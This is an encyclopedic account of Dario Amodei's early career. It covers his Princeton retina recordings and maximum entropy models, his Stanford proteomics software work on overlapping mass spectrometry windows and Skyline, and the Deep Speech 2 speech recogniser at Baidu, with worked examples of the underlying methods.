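# Dario Amodei's scientific training and early career at Baidu and Google Brain

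## Doctoral physics at Princeton: recording and modelling the retina

Dario Amodei (born 1983) is an American AI researcher and the co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. He trained as a physicist. He began his undergraduate degree at Caltech, transferred to Stanford, graduated in physics in 2006, and finished a doctorate at Princeton in 2011. He then returned to Stanford as a postdoc in the medical school. In November 2014 he joined the Chinese search company Baidu, and in October 2015 he left for Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group. In 2016, after about ten months at Google, he moved to OpenAI, then a new research laboratory.

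Biographies describe Amodei's doctorate differently. His personal website, *Dario Amodei*, calls it biophysics, and Business Roundtable's *Dario Amodei* adds computational neuroscience. The most precise description comes from the Hertz Foundation, the charity that funded his graduate study, whose profile *Dario Amodei, PhD* lists a PhD in physics with biophysics as the field. Big Technology, a newsletter that interviewed him in 2025, traces his switch from theoretical physics to biology to his father's death in 2006 after a long illness.

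Amodei's thesis, "Network-Scale Electrophysiology: Measuring and Understanding the Collective Behavior of Neural Circuits", had two advisers, according to his entry in Neurotree, an online family tree of neuroscientists. Michael Berry ran a laboratory that studied the retina, and William Bialek is a theoretical physicist who works on biological systems. The thesis combined electrophysiology, the electrical recording of nerve cells, with the study of collective behaviour, meaning patterns in a group of interacting units that nobody could predict from each unit alone. To look for these patterns, Amodei and his colleagues first had to record nearly every neuron in a circuit at once.

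### Recording a whole patch of retina

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Light-sensitive cells pass their signals through intermediate neurons to the ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. Ganglion cells signal in spikes, which are all-or-nothing voltage pulses lasting about a millisecond. Since the brain receives visual information only through the optic nerve, recording every spike from the ganglion cells that respond to one small region of a scene would, in principle, capture all the visual information the brain receives about that region. The retina also survives for hours in a dish, where an experimenter can show it any film and repeat it exactly.

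*Mapping a Complete Neural Population in the Retina*, published in 2012 by Marre, Amodei and colleagues, estimates how many cells make up a message from the retina, using the larval tiger salamander. Pairs of the salamander's ganglion cells carry overlapping information when they lie within about 200 micrometres of each other, and a circle of that radius holds roughly 200 ganglion cells. Earlier dense electrode arrays were too small to cover that circle, and larger ones recorded only one or two types of cell completely.

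The Princeton group built an array of 252 electrodes, 30 micrometres apart, on a square about 450 micrometres across. The spacing matches the distance over which a spike's electrical signal fades, so a single spike registers on several neighbouring electrodes. The array was transparent, so they could photograph the tissue through it. They pressed a piece of retina against it, with the ganglion cells facing the electrodes, and sampled the voltage on every electrode 10,000 times a second.

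An electrode outside a cell picks up voltage from all the neurons near it, so researchers have to work out which cell fired, a step called spike sorting. *Fast, Scalable, Bayesian Spike Identification for Multi-Electrode Arrays*, which describes a competing method from 2011, calls this step the bottleneck in using large arrays. Sorting is hard when two neighbouring cells fire almost together, because their combined waveform resembles neither cell's own. A sorter that mishandles these overlaps will get the correlations between neurons wrong, and the Princeton group wanted to study those correlations.

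Their method starts by flagging every voltage dip larger than six standard deviations of the noise. It groups similar dips into clusters and takes the median waveform of each cluster, across all 252 electrodes and 6.5 milliseconds, as the "template" of one putative cell. It then treats the recording as a sum of templates:

s(t) = Σ a_ij w_j(t − t_i) + e(t)

Here s(t) is the voltage on the array, w_j is the template of cell j, t_i is the time of a candidate spike, a_ij is that spike's size relative to the template, and e(t) is noise. The program finds the template that best matches a stretch of recording, checks that the implied spike has a plausible size, subtracts it, and searches what remains. This subtraction separates overlapping spikes. People still had to split about a fifth of the templates and merge duplicates by hand, but a 416-processor cluster finished most runs in one night.

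Marre and colleagues tested the sorter by adding artificial spikes to real recordings at known times. It missed or falsely detected fewer than 2.5 per cent of spikes larger than 35 microvolts, and 93 per cent of the real templates exceeded that size. When two cells had very similar templates, the sorter still undercounted how often they fired within a millisecond of each other. The group estimated that this affected about 0.2 per cent of spikes on average in those pairs.

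To measure how complete their recordings were, they filled the ganglion cells with a fluorescent dye through the optic nerve and counted them under a microscope. In the best-documented recording, they counted 242 dyed cells and sorted 228 templates, or 94 per cent. Another retina gave around 80 per cent, so the headline figure of "up to 95%" describes a good preparation rather than a typical one. Even so, nobody had previously recorded such a complete population at the level of single spikes.

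The completeness of the recording led at once to a small discovery. About 8 per cent of the cells had no measurable receptive field, the patch of the visual scene whose light and dark normally drive a ganglion cell. When shown a flickering checkerboard, the standard test, they produced no mappable average pattern. Yet they responded to a natural film as reliably as their neighbours. An experimenter selecting cells one at a time for clear responses to the standard test could easily have discarded them.

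Newer hardware soon surpassed the array. *A very large-scale microelectrode array for cellular-resolution electrophysiology* reports simultaneous spikes on 34,187 electrodes under a mouse retina. Amodei kept some interest in how far such methods could go, joining Marblestone, Zamft and many others in writing *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (2013), on the physical limits of recording a whole brain.

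### Maximum entropy models

After sorting the spikes, researchers can divide time into 20-millisecond bins and record whether each neuron fired in each bin. A group of N neurons then has 2^N possible patterns of firing and silence, or about 10^36 for 120 neurons. The Princeton researchers played a 19-second film of a fish tank 297 times, which gave about 280,000 bins, far too few to measure the probability of each pattern by counting how often it occurs.

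A maximum entropy model is the least structured probability distribution that matches a chosen set of measured statistics. Entropy, −Σ P ln P summed over all patterns, measures lack of structure and is highest when every pattern is equally likely. The modeller chooses a few averages that they can estimate reliably from the data, then finds the highest-entropy distribution that matches them. The model's other predictions follow from those averages alone.

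Suppose the only measurements are how often each neuron fires. The maximum entropy model then has every neuron firing independently. Adding the correlation between each pair of neurons gives the pairwise model:

P(σ) = (1/Z) exp(Σ h_i σ_i + ½ Σ J_ij σ_i σ_j)

In this formula σ stands for a whole pattern, with σ_i = +1 if neuron i fires and −1 if it doesn't. The number h_i sets how readily neuron i fires. J_ij is positive if neurons i and j tend to do the same thing and negative if they tend to differ, and the factor of ½ is needed because the sum counts each pair twice. Z makes the probabilities add up to one. For 120 neurons the model has 120 values of h and 7,140 of J. A computer adjusts these until the model's averages match the measured ones, which happens for only one set of values.

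Physicists know the formula as the Ising model of a magnet, with spikes in place of atomic spins. *Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons* (Tkačik, Marre and colleagues, 2013) stresses that the equivalence is mathematical and does not assume that the retina is in thermal equilibrium. J_ij is also not the strength of a synapse, since two cells with no connection can have a positive J_ij because the same bright patch of film excites both.

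A year earlier, *The simplest maximum entropy model for collective behavior in a neural network* (Tkačik, Marre and colleagues, 2012), which Amodei also co-authored, had described a much cruder model. It ignored which neurons fired and kept only K, the number that fired in the same bin. The model has to reproduce only the measured distribution P(K), so it gives equal probability to all patterns with the same K. Each pattern's probability is P(K) divided by the number of patterns with that K, and no fitting is necessary.

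An invented example shows what can be learned from P(K). Suppose three neurons are all silent in 70 per cent of bins, one fires in 20 per cent, two in 7 per cent and all three in 3 per cent. The average number firing is 0.20 + 2 × 0.07 + 3 × 0.03 = 0.43, so each neuron fires with probability 0.43 / 3, or about 0.143. The last column shows what would happen if three such neurons fired independently.

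| K | Number of patterns | P(K) | Probability of each pattern | P(K) under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.629 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.067 | 0.316 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.07 | 0.023 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.003 |

If the neurons fired independently, all three would fire together with probability 0.143 cubed, or about 0.003, a tenth of the 0.03 in the example. There would also be too little silence and far too many lone spikes. The neurons in the example tend to fire together or not at all, so strongly that all three firing is more likely than any particular pair firing without the third.

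Real ganglion cells show the same tendency. Tkačik and colleagues used 160 of the roughly 200 cells in a patch and found that almost any two of them were only weakly correlated. But in groups of 40, the distribution of K was far from what independence predicts, because weak correlations add up when nearly every pair has one. Someone looking only at pairs might reasonably have missed this and treated the cells as independent.

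The 2013 paper restored the neurons' identities to the model and covered groups of up to 120 cells. Earlier studies had found that the pairwise model worked well for groups of 10 to 15. Tkačik and colleagues found that from about 40 neurons upward it needed an extra term to make it match P(K) as well. With that term, the "K-pairwise" model described the data very well. It also predicted with high accuracy whether one neuron would fire, based on the others' activity. This redundancy between neurons could let the brain correct errors in the signal, though a model of the retina's output cannot show that the brain does so.

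Activity in the model also fell into a small number of recurring "collective modes", an idea that researchers continued to use after Amodei left the field. *Error-Robust Modes of the Retinal Population Code* describes a different model, fitted to about 150 salamander cells, in which the modes recurred far more reliably across repeated showings of a film than individual firing patterns did. Whole-population analysis has not replaced the older approach of sorting ganglion cells into types and identifying the visual feature each type detects. *Clustering of Neural Activity* argues for the population view but acknowledges that the cell-type view is better established and that most readers will find the population view unfamiliar.

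### Is the retina near a critical point?

The boldest claim based on these recordings came in 2012, when Tkačik and colleagues argued that the retina is very close to a critical point. In physics, a critical point is a setting, such as a particular temperature, at which a material is on the boundary between two kinds of order and its fluctuations become very large.

They compare energy with entropy. The energy of a pattern measures how improbable it is, and equals the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of complete silence to the probability of the pattern, so silence has zero energy. The entropy at a given K is the logarithm of the number of patterns with K spikes. In the three-neuron example, a pattern with one spike has energy ln(0.70 / 0.067) = 2.35, and the entropy at K = 1 is ln 3 = 1.10. Patterns with more spikes are individually rarer, but there are more of them, up to half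 the population. In an ordinary large system, these two effects balance at a single energy per neuron, and the system spends nearly all its time there. If energy and entropy rise by equal amounts, they balance at every energy. The system then ranges over many energies, and its specific heat, which measures the size of the energy fluctuations, grows without limit.

Extrapolating from sets of up to 160 cells to an infinite population, the group found that entropy plotted against energy approached a straight line with slope 0.999 ± 0.004. A slope of exactly one would be a critical point, and an unusual one even in physics. The group also had evidence that didn't depend on a model. The probability that every neuron is silent fell surprisingly slowly as they added cells, which implies that average energy and total entropy cancel to within about 5 per cent. They wrote that this near-cancellation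 does not prove that entropy equals energy at all energies. By 2013 the group acknowledged "some controversy" over this and related claims. They returned to the subject in 2015 with "Thermodynamics and signatures of criticality in a network of neurons", which Neurotree lists among Amodei's publications.

In 2017 Marcel Nonnenmacher and colleagues objected that subsampling and shared input can produce the same signature in a population with nothing special about it. The algebra of the simplest model shows why the objection bites. Rearranging its definitions gives

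energy(K) = entropy(K) + ln[P(0) / P(K)]

The quantities in the 2012 plot come from dividing every term by N, the number of neurons. Energy and entropy per neuron become equal if the last term, divided by N, goes to zero as N grows. For independent neurons with fixed firing rates it does not, because large departures from the average K become exponentially rare. It does if the neurons share an input, such as the brightness of the film, that moves all their firing rates up and down together over a wide range, including near-darkness in which almost none of them fire. In a large group, the fraction of neurons firing then follows the input, so P(K) falls only about as fast as 1/N and its logarithm grows far more slowly than N. The straight line with slope one therefore appears even though no neuron influences any other.

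Subsampling matters because the group extrapolated from random subsets of different sizes, all drawn from the same 160 cells. The average correlation between two cells is the same in a random subset of 20 as in one of 100, so the spread of K grows in proportion to N, whereas for independent neurons it would grow only as the square root of N. Large fluctuations are therefore almost guaranteed if the correlations are positive on average. The 2012 paper nearly makes this point when it notes that physicists usually weaken the couplings in a model as it grows, which nobody can do with measured correlations.

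Tkačik and colleagues had already given part of an answer in 2013, arguing that the brain cannot tell whether correlations come from the stimulus or from the circuit, since it receives only the spikes. That is a fair defence of studying the statistics of the retina's output, whatever produces them, but it does not support the stronger claim that evolution or learning has tuned the circuit to a critical point. The straight line alone is weak evidence for tuning, because a film of a fish tank supplies the kind of shared input that would produce it. The measurements remain valid, as does the finding that ganglion cells fire together far more often than chance would predict.

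### Amodei's part in the work

The 2012 mapping paper marks Olivier Marre and Amodei as equal contributors. Its statement of roles lists Amodei among those who designed the research, performed it and wrote the paper, but not among those who analysed the data. Big Technology says he co-invented the new sensor because he was dissatisfied with existing ways of measuring the retina's signals, and that building one was unusual for Berry's laboratory. The Hertz Foundation credits him with new devices for recording from both inside and outside cells; the 252-electrode array records from outside them.

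Gašper Tkačik is first author of all three modelling papers, and Amodei is fourth of six authors in 2012 and third of six in 2013. Since those papers rest on recordings Amodei helped to make possible, his main contribution was probably data, and Tkačik, Bialek and Berry probably led the theory. But his doctoral work also included statistical mechanics models of neural circuits, according to the foundation's profile. He put his name to the criticality claim, but calling it his own would overstate his role.

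The Hertz Foundation awarded Amodei a fellowship in 2007 and its Thesis Prize in 2011. In the foundation's *Dario Amodei* (2024), he said the fellowship had opened doors and exposed him to new ideas at every point in his career.

Stephanie Palmer, a contemporary of Amodei's at Princeton, told Big Technology that he wanted to understand what every cell in a complete population of neurons was doing, and that the eye itself was never the attraction. "He wasn't trying to be an ophthalmologist," she said. Berry told the publication that Amodei was the most talented graduate student he had ever had, and also "kind of a proud person", used to praise that he didn't get at Princeton. Berry said Amodei cared about technological progress and teamwork, while academic science mostly rewards individual achievement.

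## Postdoctoral work at Stanford: measuring proteins, and the turn to machine learning

After Princeton, Amodei joined Parag Mallick's laboratory at the Stanford School of Medicine. The lab's website lists him among its former members. Mallick had trained in clinical proteomics, the large-scale measurement of the proteins in a sample. According to the Hertz Foundation, Amodei applied mass spectrometry to network models of a cell's proteins and to the search for cancer biomarkers, molecules whose presence or amount reveals a disease. Big Technology reports that he studied proteins in and around tumours, aiming to detect metastatic cells, the ones that spread.

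His best-documented work at Stanford concerns how to measure proteins. As with spike sorting in the retina, his instrument picked up many sources at once, and he needed software to separate them.

### How a mass spectrometer identifies proteins

A mass spectrometer measures the mass-to-charge ratio (m/z) of electrically charged molecules. Whole proteins are awkward to measure this way, so researchers first use an enzyme to cut them at predictable points into short chains of amino acids, called peptides. They then push the mixture through a narrow column. Different peptides take different times to get through, and the spectrometer measures each one as it comes out.

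Mass alone can't identify a peptide, because two peptides may contain the same amino acids in a different order. The instrument therefore selects the peptides in a range of m/z, called a window, breaks them up and measures the fragments. Peptides tend to break at the links between amino acids, which produces a series of fragments, each one amino acid longer than the last. If two neighbouring fragments differ by 57 mass units, the extra amino acid is glycine; if they differ by 71, it is alanine. Software compares the set of fragments with those that known proteins would produce.

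For years researchers had two ways of choosing what to fragment. In the discovery approach, the instrument surveys everything coming out of the column and fragments the strongest signals. This can identify tens of thousands of peptides in one run, but the selection is partly random, so a rare peptide may be detected in one run and missed in the next. In the targeted approach, researchers list the peptides they want beforehand, and the instrument keeps returning to them, using windows only 0.2 to 3 m/z wide. The measurements are sensitive and repeatable, but the list is limited to tens or hundreds of peptides.

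Data-independent acquisition is meant to combine the benefits of both. The instrument steps through a fixed series of wide windows and fragments everything in each one. Twenty windows, each 20 m/z wide, cover the range from 500 to 900 in about 2.5 seconds, and then the cycle starts again. This measures everything in the range, but each reading mixes fragments from many peptides. Narrower windows would reduce the mixing, but the instrument would then have to cover a smaller range, take longer over each cycle or spend less time on each window.

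### Separating fragments with overlapping windows

In *Improving Precursor Selectivity in Data-Independent Acquisition Using Overlapping Windows* (2019), Amodei, Egertson and colleagues got much of the benefit of narrow windows while keeping the wide ones. On every second cycle, they shifted all the windows down by 10 m/z, half a window's width. Peptides in the left and right halves of a window then have different neighbours in the next cycle, which lets software work out which half a fragment came from.

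Suppose a particular fragment gives a reading of 100 in the window from 860 to 880, and 70 in the window from 870 to 890. The two windows cover three strips, each 10 m/z wide. If b, c and d are the amounts of the fragment that come from the three strips, in order, then

b + c = 100

c + d = 70

Two equations can't determine three unknowns, and c could be anything from 0 to 70. If the last strip happened to be empty, d would be zero, so c would be 70 and b would be 30. The software can't assume that, but a neighbouring window may settle the matter. Say the window from 850 to 870 gives a reading of 30. With a as the amount from its first strip,

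a + b = 30

No amount can be negative, so b is at most 30 and c is at most 70. They have to add up to 100, so the three equations are enough to fix all four unknowns, with b at 30, c at 70, and a and d both at zero.

Because real readings contain noise, the program searches for the non-negative amounts that come closest to reproducing all the readings, a standard technique called non-negative least squares. It writes the problem as XA = Y, where Y holds the measured readings, A holds the unknown amounts from each strip, and X is a grid of ones and zeros that records which strips each window covered. For each scan, the program uses 40 neighbouring scans to solve for 41 strips, with one extra row to stabilise the answer. It saves time by working on small blocks of the grid, and could process about 1,000 fragments across 56,000 scans in ten minutes.

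To test the method, the group added known amounts of peptides from six cow proteins to a complex mixture of yeast peptides. They compared overlapping windows with ordinary 20 m/z windows and with 10 m/z windows, which show the result of perfectly separating the two halves of a 20 m/z window.

| Windows | Range covered (m/z) | Detections of the cow peptides | Smallest measurable amount (femtomoles) |
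|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/z, ordinary | 500–900 | 321 | 7.85 |
| 20 m/z, overlapping | 490–900 | 376 | 4.78 |
| 10 m/z, ordinary | 500–700 | 411 | 3.92 |

The detections cover 32 peptides, and a peptide detected at several concentrations counts once for each. Overlapping the windows raised the number of detections by 17 per cent. The smallest amount the group could measure reliably, averaged over the same peptides, fell by 39 per cent. Amodei and colleagues call this a 64 per cent improvement because the old average, 7.85, is 64 per cent larger than the new one, 4.78. For one peptide the limit fell much further, from more than 96 femtomoles to 3.6, because the software removed a single strong interfering signal.

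They also reported that overlapping the windows roughly doubled selectivity, the share of the signal that comes from the right peptide, but the evidence for this is less convincing than the counts of detected peptides. They added up all the signal at the relevant fragment masses, assuming that most of it was interference, and found about half as much with overlapping windows as with ordinary ones. But the total for overlapping windows was also lower than for the 10 m/z windows, which should have had the least interference, so this measure can only be a rough guide.

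The separation isn't perfect. A strip's signal rises and falls as the peptide leaves the column, but the equations treat it as constant from one cycle to the next. The software corrects for this by smoothing and interpolating, but an interfering signal thousands of times stronger than the one of interest can still leave an error big enough to matter. The instrument also still collects all the ions in the wide window, so a very abundant peptide can crowd out a rare one before the software processes the data.

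The group then used the method on yeast treated with rapamycin, a drug that extends lifespan in organisms from yeast to mice. They looked at the proteasome, which cells use to break down unwanted proteins. Eight of the 12 proteins they detected in its cutting core had become more abundant, while parts of the unit that feeds proteins into the core had become scarcer. They suggested that the increase in core proteins might help ageing cells clear damaged proteins, and said this needed further study.

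Earlier methods had used both overlapping windows and this kind of algebra. *Data‐independent acquisition‐based SWATH‐MS for quantitative proteomics*, a tutorial, describes an earlier scheme with an overlap of 1 m/z, meant to protect peptides at the edges of a window. Egertson and others had used similar equations to separate fragments from five narrow windows measured together, but filling those windows one after another took time and could reduce sensitivity. The half-window shift needed no new hardware and almost no extra measuring time. Researchers are still working on the underlying problem. *Dynamic Quadrupole Selection to Associate Precursor Masses with MS/MS Products* (Mertz, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also overlaps consecutive windows and varies the window's width while the instrument is collecting ions.

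Amodei is listed first among the paper's ten authors, a position that in this field usually goes to the person who did the largest share of the work. The paper came out in January 2019, more than four years after he left Stanford.

### Programming for Skyline

The software for separating the windows is part of Skyline, an open-source program for analysing mass spectrometry data. Skyline comes from the University of Washington laboratory of Michael MacCoss, the last author of the 2019 paper. Amodei also worked on how Skyline recognises peptides. *A Multi-Instrument, Skyline-Based Comparison of DIA Peptide Detection and Statistical Confidence Tools* (Amodei, Marsh and colleagues, 2014), a conference poster from his time at Stanford, records this work.

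When a peptide leaves the column, the signals from its fragments rise and fall together, forming a peak. The software has to find that peak among peaks produced by noise or other peptides. In 2013 Skyline was far worse at this than two competing programs. Amodei and colleagues first had it search only around the time they expected the peptide to appear, which helped. They then added mProphet, a machine-learning method that other researchers had published in 2011.

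mProphet gives each candidate peak a score made up of several features, such as its height, its shape and how closely the fragments rise and fall together. To decide how much each feature should count, it uses decoys, invented peptides that should not be in the sample. A technique called linear discriminant analysis finds the weights that best separate real candidates from decoys. The decoys also show how often a given score occurs by chance, so the program can estimate how many of its detections are false.

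With mProphet, Skyline matched or slightly outperformed the other programs in tests covering more than half a million combinations of peptide and run. But in a May 2015 comparison of how many peptides five programs could identify, Skyline came last with 27,121, against 42,439 for the leader. By October 2016, Skyline's developers had raised its count to 42,517, the highest of the five. These numbers come from slides by the developers, who list "Dario Amodei (Mallick Lab, Stanford)" under January 2014 in their history of the work. The program still offers trained scoring models, and Skyline's *Advanced Peak Picking Models* shows users how to build their own.

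According to what appears to be Amodei's own CV, on the profile site Lessie, he contributed 14,000 lines of code and helped teach a week-long Skyline course in Zurich. No other source confirms these details.

### What physics allows in a mouse brain

In a 2013 study on which Amodei was seventh of 18 authors, Marblestone and colleagues asked what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse brain a thousand times a second. They set out the requirements, then checked each recording technology against them. A mouse brain has about 75 million neurons, so even one bit per neuron per millisecond comes to 75 billion bits a second. The equipment should not take up more than 1 per cent of the brain's volume or warm the brain by more than about 2 °C. They estimated that this temperature limit would allow 40 milliwatts of added heat.

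Two-photon microscopy fails on heat. In this technique a laser makes a fluorescent marker inside a neuron glow, and the brightness shows how active the neuron is. The laser has to deliver at least one pulse to each neuron for every measurement, and a typical pulse carries 0.1 billionths of a joule. Rounding the number of neurons up to 100 million gives

10⁸ neurons × 1,000 pulses per second × 10⁻¹⁰ joules = 10 watts

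That is 250 times the limit. The group described their heat limit as a first approximation and probably too strict, but the method would still exceed a limit ten times higher. Much brighter markers could reduce the power to about 100 milliwatts, which is still more than double the group's limit.

Electrodes pose less of a heating problem, but recording a whole brain would take an enormous number of them. A spike fades into the noise about 130 micrometres from the cell, so roughly 130,000 electrodes could in principle pick up every neuron. Each electrode would record about 800 neurons, and the group calculated that a single noisy voltage trace might not carry enough information to tell so many apart. They took about 100 neurons per electrode as a rough limit for spike sorting, which would require 750,000 electrodes. Existing software could optimistically manage about ten, which would require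 7.5 million. Dense arrays of the kind Amodei had used on the retina recorded about one cell per electrode.

### Leaving biology

Amodei has said he left biology because it was too complicated for people to understand. He told Big Technology in 2025 that the underlying problems had felt "beyond human scale" and would have needed hundreds or thousands of researchers. AI seemed to him the only technology that could make them solvable.

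Amodei gave more detail in a 2026 podcast interview with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). A cell can make different versions of a protein from the same gene, attach chemical groups to them afterwards and combine them with other proteins. Amodei said he was "starting to despair" at this complexity. Around the same time he noticed AlexNet, a neural network that in 2012 had beaten older methods of recognising objects in photographs by a wide margin. A neural network is a machine-learning model made of layers of simple connected units, and a computer uses data to adjust the strength of the connections. Amodei thought such systems had something in common with the brain but could grow larger, and might one day learn biology. He had been planning to become a professor, but AI research needed a lot of computing power, most of which was in industry.

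Amodei recalled this more than a decade later, when he was running an AI company. The 2014 poster supports part of the story, since it shows him applying machine learning to biology before he joined Baidu. But its method, linear discriminant analysis, dates from the 1930s and weighs a short list of features that people have chosen. The poster doesn't mention neural networks or AlexNet, so it can't show what he thought of them at the time.

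His Stanford research makes the despair easy to believe. In the yeast experiment, the group looked for 64 proteins involved in a single cellular process and failed to detect half of them because the spectrometer was not sensitive enough. Thousands of extra researchers, human or artificial, might have designed a better spectrometer, but they could not have analysed proteins that this one missed. Much of his published work was about the difficulty of obtaining biological data, although his later explanation concentrates on how hard the data is to understand.

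Amodei considered founding a start-up and then leaned towards Google, according to Big Technology. But Andrew Ng, a well-known machine-learning researcher with a $100 million budget from Baidu, was assembling a team there to work on speech recognition, among other things. Ng contacted Amodei, who then applied.

Some of the team were unsure about the application. Greg Diamos, an early member, recalled that they found Amodei's background impressive but saw it as biology rather than machine learning. Diamos then read some of the code Amodei had written at Stanford and urged the others to hire him. He recalled thinking that "anyone who can write this has got to be an amazingly good programmer".

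## Speech recognition at Baidu: Deep Speech 2

Amodei joined Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab, in Sunnyvale, California, in November 2014. Ng, who had founded the Google Brain team, was also new to Baidu. MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (August 2014) called him "newly appointed". Adam Coates, the lab's director, told the conference organiser RE-WORK that its mission was to build AI that would matter to hundreds of millions of people. In late 2014 the lab began work on a speech recogniser called Deep Speech.

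Deep Speech was a neural network. Its parameters are the strengths of the connections in the network, numbers that multiply the signals passing through it. Training usually starts from random parameters. The computer feeds in an example, such as a recording, compares the output with the right answer and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. The computer then uses calculus to work out which way to nudge each parameter to reduce the loss. After many rounds, the network should also work on recordings that weren't in its training data.

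Almost all of this is multiplication and addition, and much of it can happen at the same time. Graphics processors, chips originally designed to draw images for video games, are good at doing many such calculations at once. In his lecture *Nuts and Bolts of Applying Deep Learning*, Ng said the best performance needed both a large network and a lot of data. At Baidu he had therefore put AI researchers and computer systems engineers side by side.

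### From a chain of components to one network

Most speech recognisers of the time were chains of separate parts. The first part turned sound into features that engineers had chosen. An acoustic model estimated which phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, those features represented. A pronunciation dictionary matched the phonemes to words, and a language model scored how plausible each sequence of words was. Many systems already used a neural network as the acoustic model, but specialists designed and tuned the other parts and had to redo much of that work for each new language.

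*Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) replaced most of the chain with end-to-end learning, which means training one neural network to go from raw input to final output. The network turned sound into letters without using phonemes. It got 16.0 per cent of words wrong on a standard test of telephone conversations, the best published result at the time. But it was small, with five layers, and the lab came to think that a network that simple couldn't make use of thousands of hours of speech. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) describes its much larger successor.

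### How Deep Speech 2 works

The input is a spectrogram, a grid that records how much power the sound has at each frequency in each short slice of time. Convolutional layers first slide small filters across the grid, and each filter responds to a particular local pattern wherever it occurs. The first Deep Speech slid its filters along time only. Deep Speech 2 also slides them along frequency, which helps the network cope with different voices. Replacing one time-only layer with three that slide along both cut the error on a set of noisy recordings from 19.36 to 14.74 per cent.

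The filters can also skip ahead several slices at a time, which leaves fewer steps for later layers to process. The network needs at least one step for each symbol it produces. Skipping caused no trouble in Mandarin, because speech in the training data contained only 3.3 characters a second, but English speech contained 14.1. The team solved this by having the English network output pairs of letters where it could, so that "cat" became "ca" and "t".

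The recurrent layers come next and go through the recording in order. At each step, a unit combines the current input with its own output from the step before, so information from early in a sentence can affect how the network interprets a later sound. Later sounds also help to identify earlier ones, so a second set of units runs backwards from the end, and the layer adds the two results. Seven of the best English model's eleven layers were recurrent.

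At every step, the final layer gives a probability for each possible symbol. In the simplest English version, the symbols are the letters, a space, an apostrophe and a "blank", which means no new letter.

Training such a network poses a problem, because a transcript gives the words in a recording but not the moment when each letter occurs. The team used a loss called connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Alex Graves and colleagues had introduced in 2006. It adds up the probabilities of every possible alignment between the text and the audio. Suppose a recording of the word "no" has three steps, and the network gives these invented probabilities:

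| Step | n | o | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

To read off the text, the program merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks. Five sequences produce "no":

- n, n, o: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.108
- n, o, o: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.144
- n, blank, o: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.108
- n, o, blank: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.072
- blank, n, o: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.054

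The total is 0.486, and the loss is −ln 0.486, or about 0.72. Training pushes the total towards one without anyone having to mark where the "n" ends. Real recordings have too many alignments to list, but an efficient algorithm can add up their probabilities. Moving that calculation onto the graphics processors saved 95 minutes in each pass through the English data.

The network's spelling is sometimes only phonetic. Hannun and colleagues give the example of "bostin" for "Boston", and their network once turned "are there any tickets" into "arther n tickets". Both versions of Deep Speech therefore search for the transcript y with the highest score

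Q(y) = log p_net(y) + α log p_lang(y) + β × (number of words in y)

Here p_net is the probability from the network and p_lang is the probability from a separate language model, which estimates how likely each word is to follow the previous few. α sets the language model's weight. The last term, weighted by β, offsets the language model's bias towards short transcripts, since each extra word multiplies the probability by another number below one. For Deep Speech 2, the team built the English language model from 250 million lines of web text. This model cut the error of a nine-layer network from 14.93 to 9.52 per cent, so a good deal of the system's accuracy came from a component outside the end-to-end network.

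Networks this deep are hard to train, so the team used two techniques to keep training stable. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network to a standard average and spread, which reduced the deepest network's error by 12 per cent. SortaGrad, which the team invented, presents the recordings from shortest to longest during the first pass through the data, because long recordings can destabilise training early on.

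### Data and computing power

The team trained the English system on 11,940 hours of speech and the Mandarin system on 9,400. About 8,600 of the English hours were Baidu's own. Some of these began as long recordings with unreliable transcripts, so the team used an earlier network to line up the text with the sound, cut the recordings at silences and discarded pieces whose transcripts seemed wrong. This reduced the transcripts' error rate from 17 to 5 per cent and kept more than half of the material. The team also added background noise to 40 per cent of the recordings during training.

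Training one model took tens of exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion arithmetic operations), which would have taken a single graphics processor three to six weeks. The team divided each batch of recordings among 8 or 16 processors, each with its own copy of the network. After every batch, the processors added their adjustments together, which kept the copies identical. Sixteen processors performed about 50 trillion operations a second, enough to finish 20 exaflops in roughly four and a half days. Most models took three to five days to train, so the researchers could test an idea within a week.

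### Comparison with human transcribers

Word error rate is the number of words substituted, deleted or inserted in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. The team measured the human error rate by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to transcribe the same recordings. Two workers transcribed each clip, and the team used the better transcript.

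| Test | Deep Speech (2014), % | Deep Speech 2, % | Human workers, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal*, read aloud, 1992 set | 4.94 | 3.60 | 5.03 |
| *Wall Street Journal*, read aloud, 1993 set | 6.94 | 4.98 | 8.08 |
| Audiobooks, clean | 7.89 | 5.33 | 5.83 |
| Audiobooks, harder | 21.74 | 13.25 | 12.69 |
| American and Canadian accents | 15.01 | 7.55 | 4.85 |
| British, Irish and other Commonwealth accents | 28.46 | 13.56 | 8.15 |
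| European accents | 31.20 | 17.55 | 12.76 |
| Indian accents | 45.35 | 22.44 | 22.15 |
| Real background noise | 67.94 | 21.79 | 11.84 |
| Simulated background noise | 80.27 | 45.05 | 31.33 |

Deep Speech 2 made fewer errors than the online workers on three of the four read-speech tests. It did worse than the workers on every group of accents, though only slightly on the Indian one, and made nearly twice as many errors in real noise. The workers were scored on the better of two attempts, which favoured them, but they were not professional transcribers. The system had also trained on other recordings from the newspaper and audiobook collections used in the read-speech tests, so its wins came on the material most like its training data. Its improvement over the first Deep Speech is easier to interpret. It was large on every test, and largest in absolute terms on the noisy ones.

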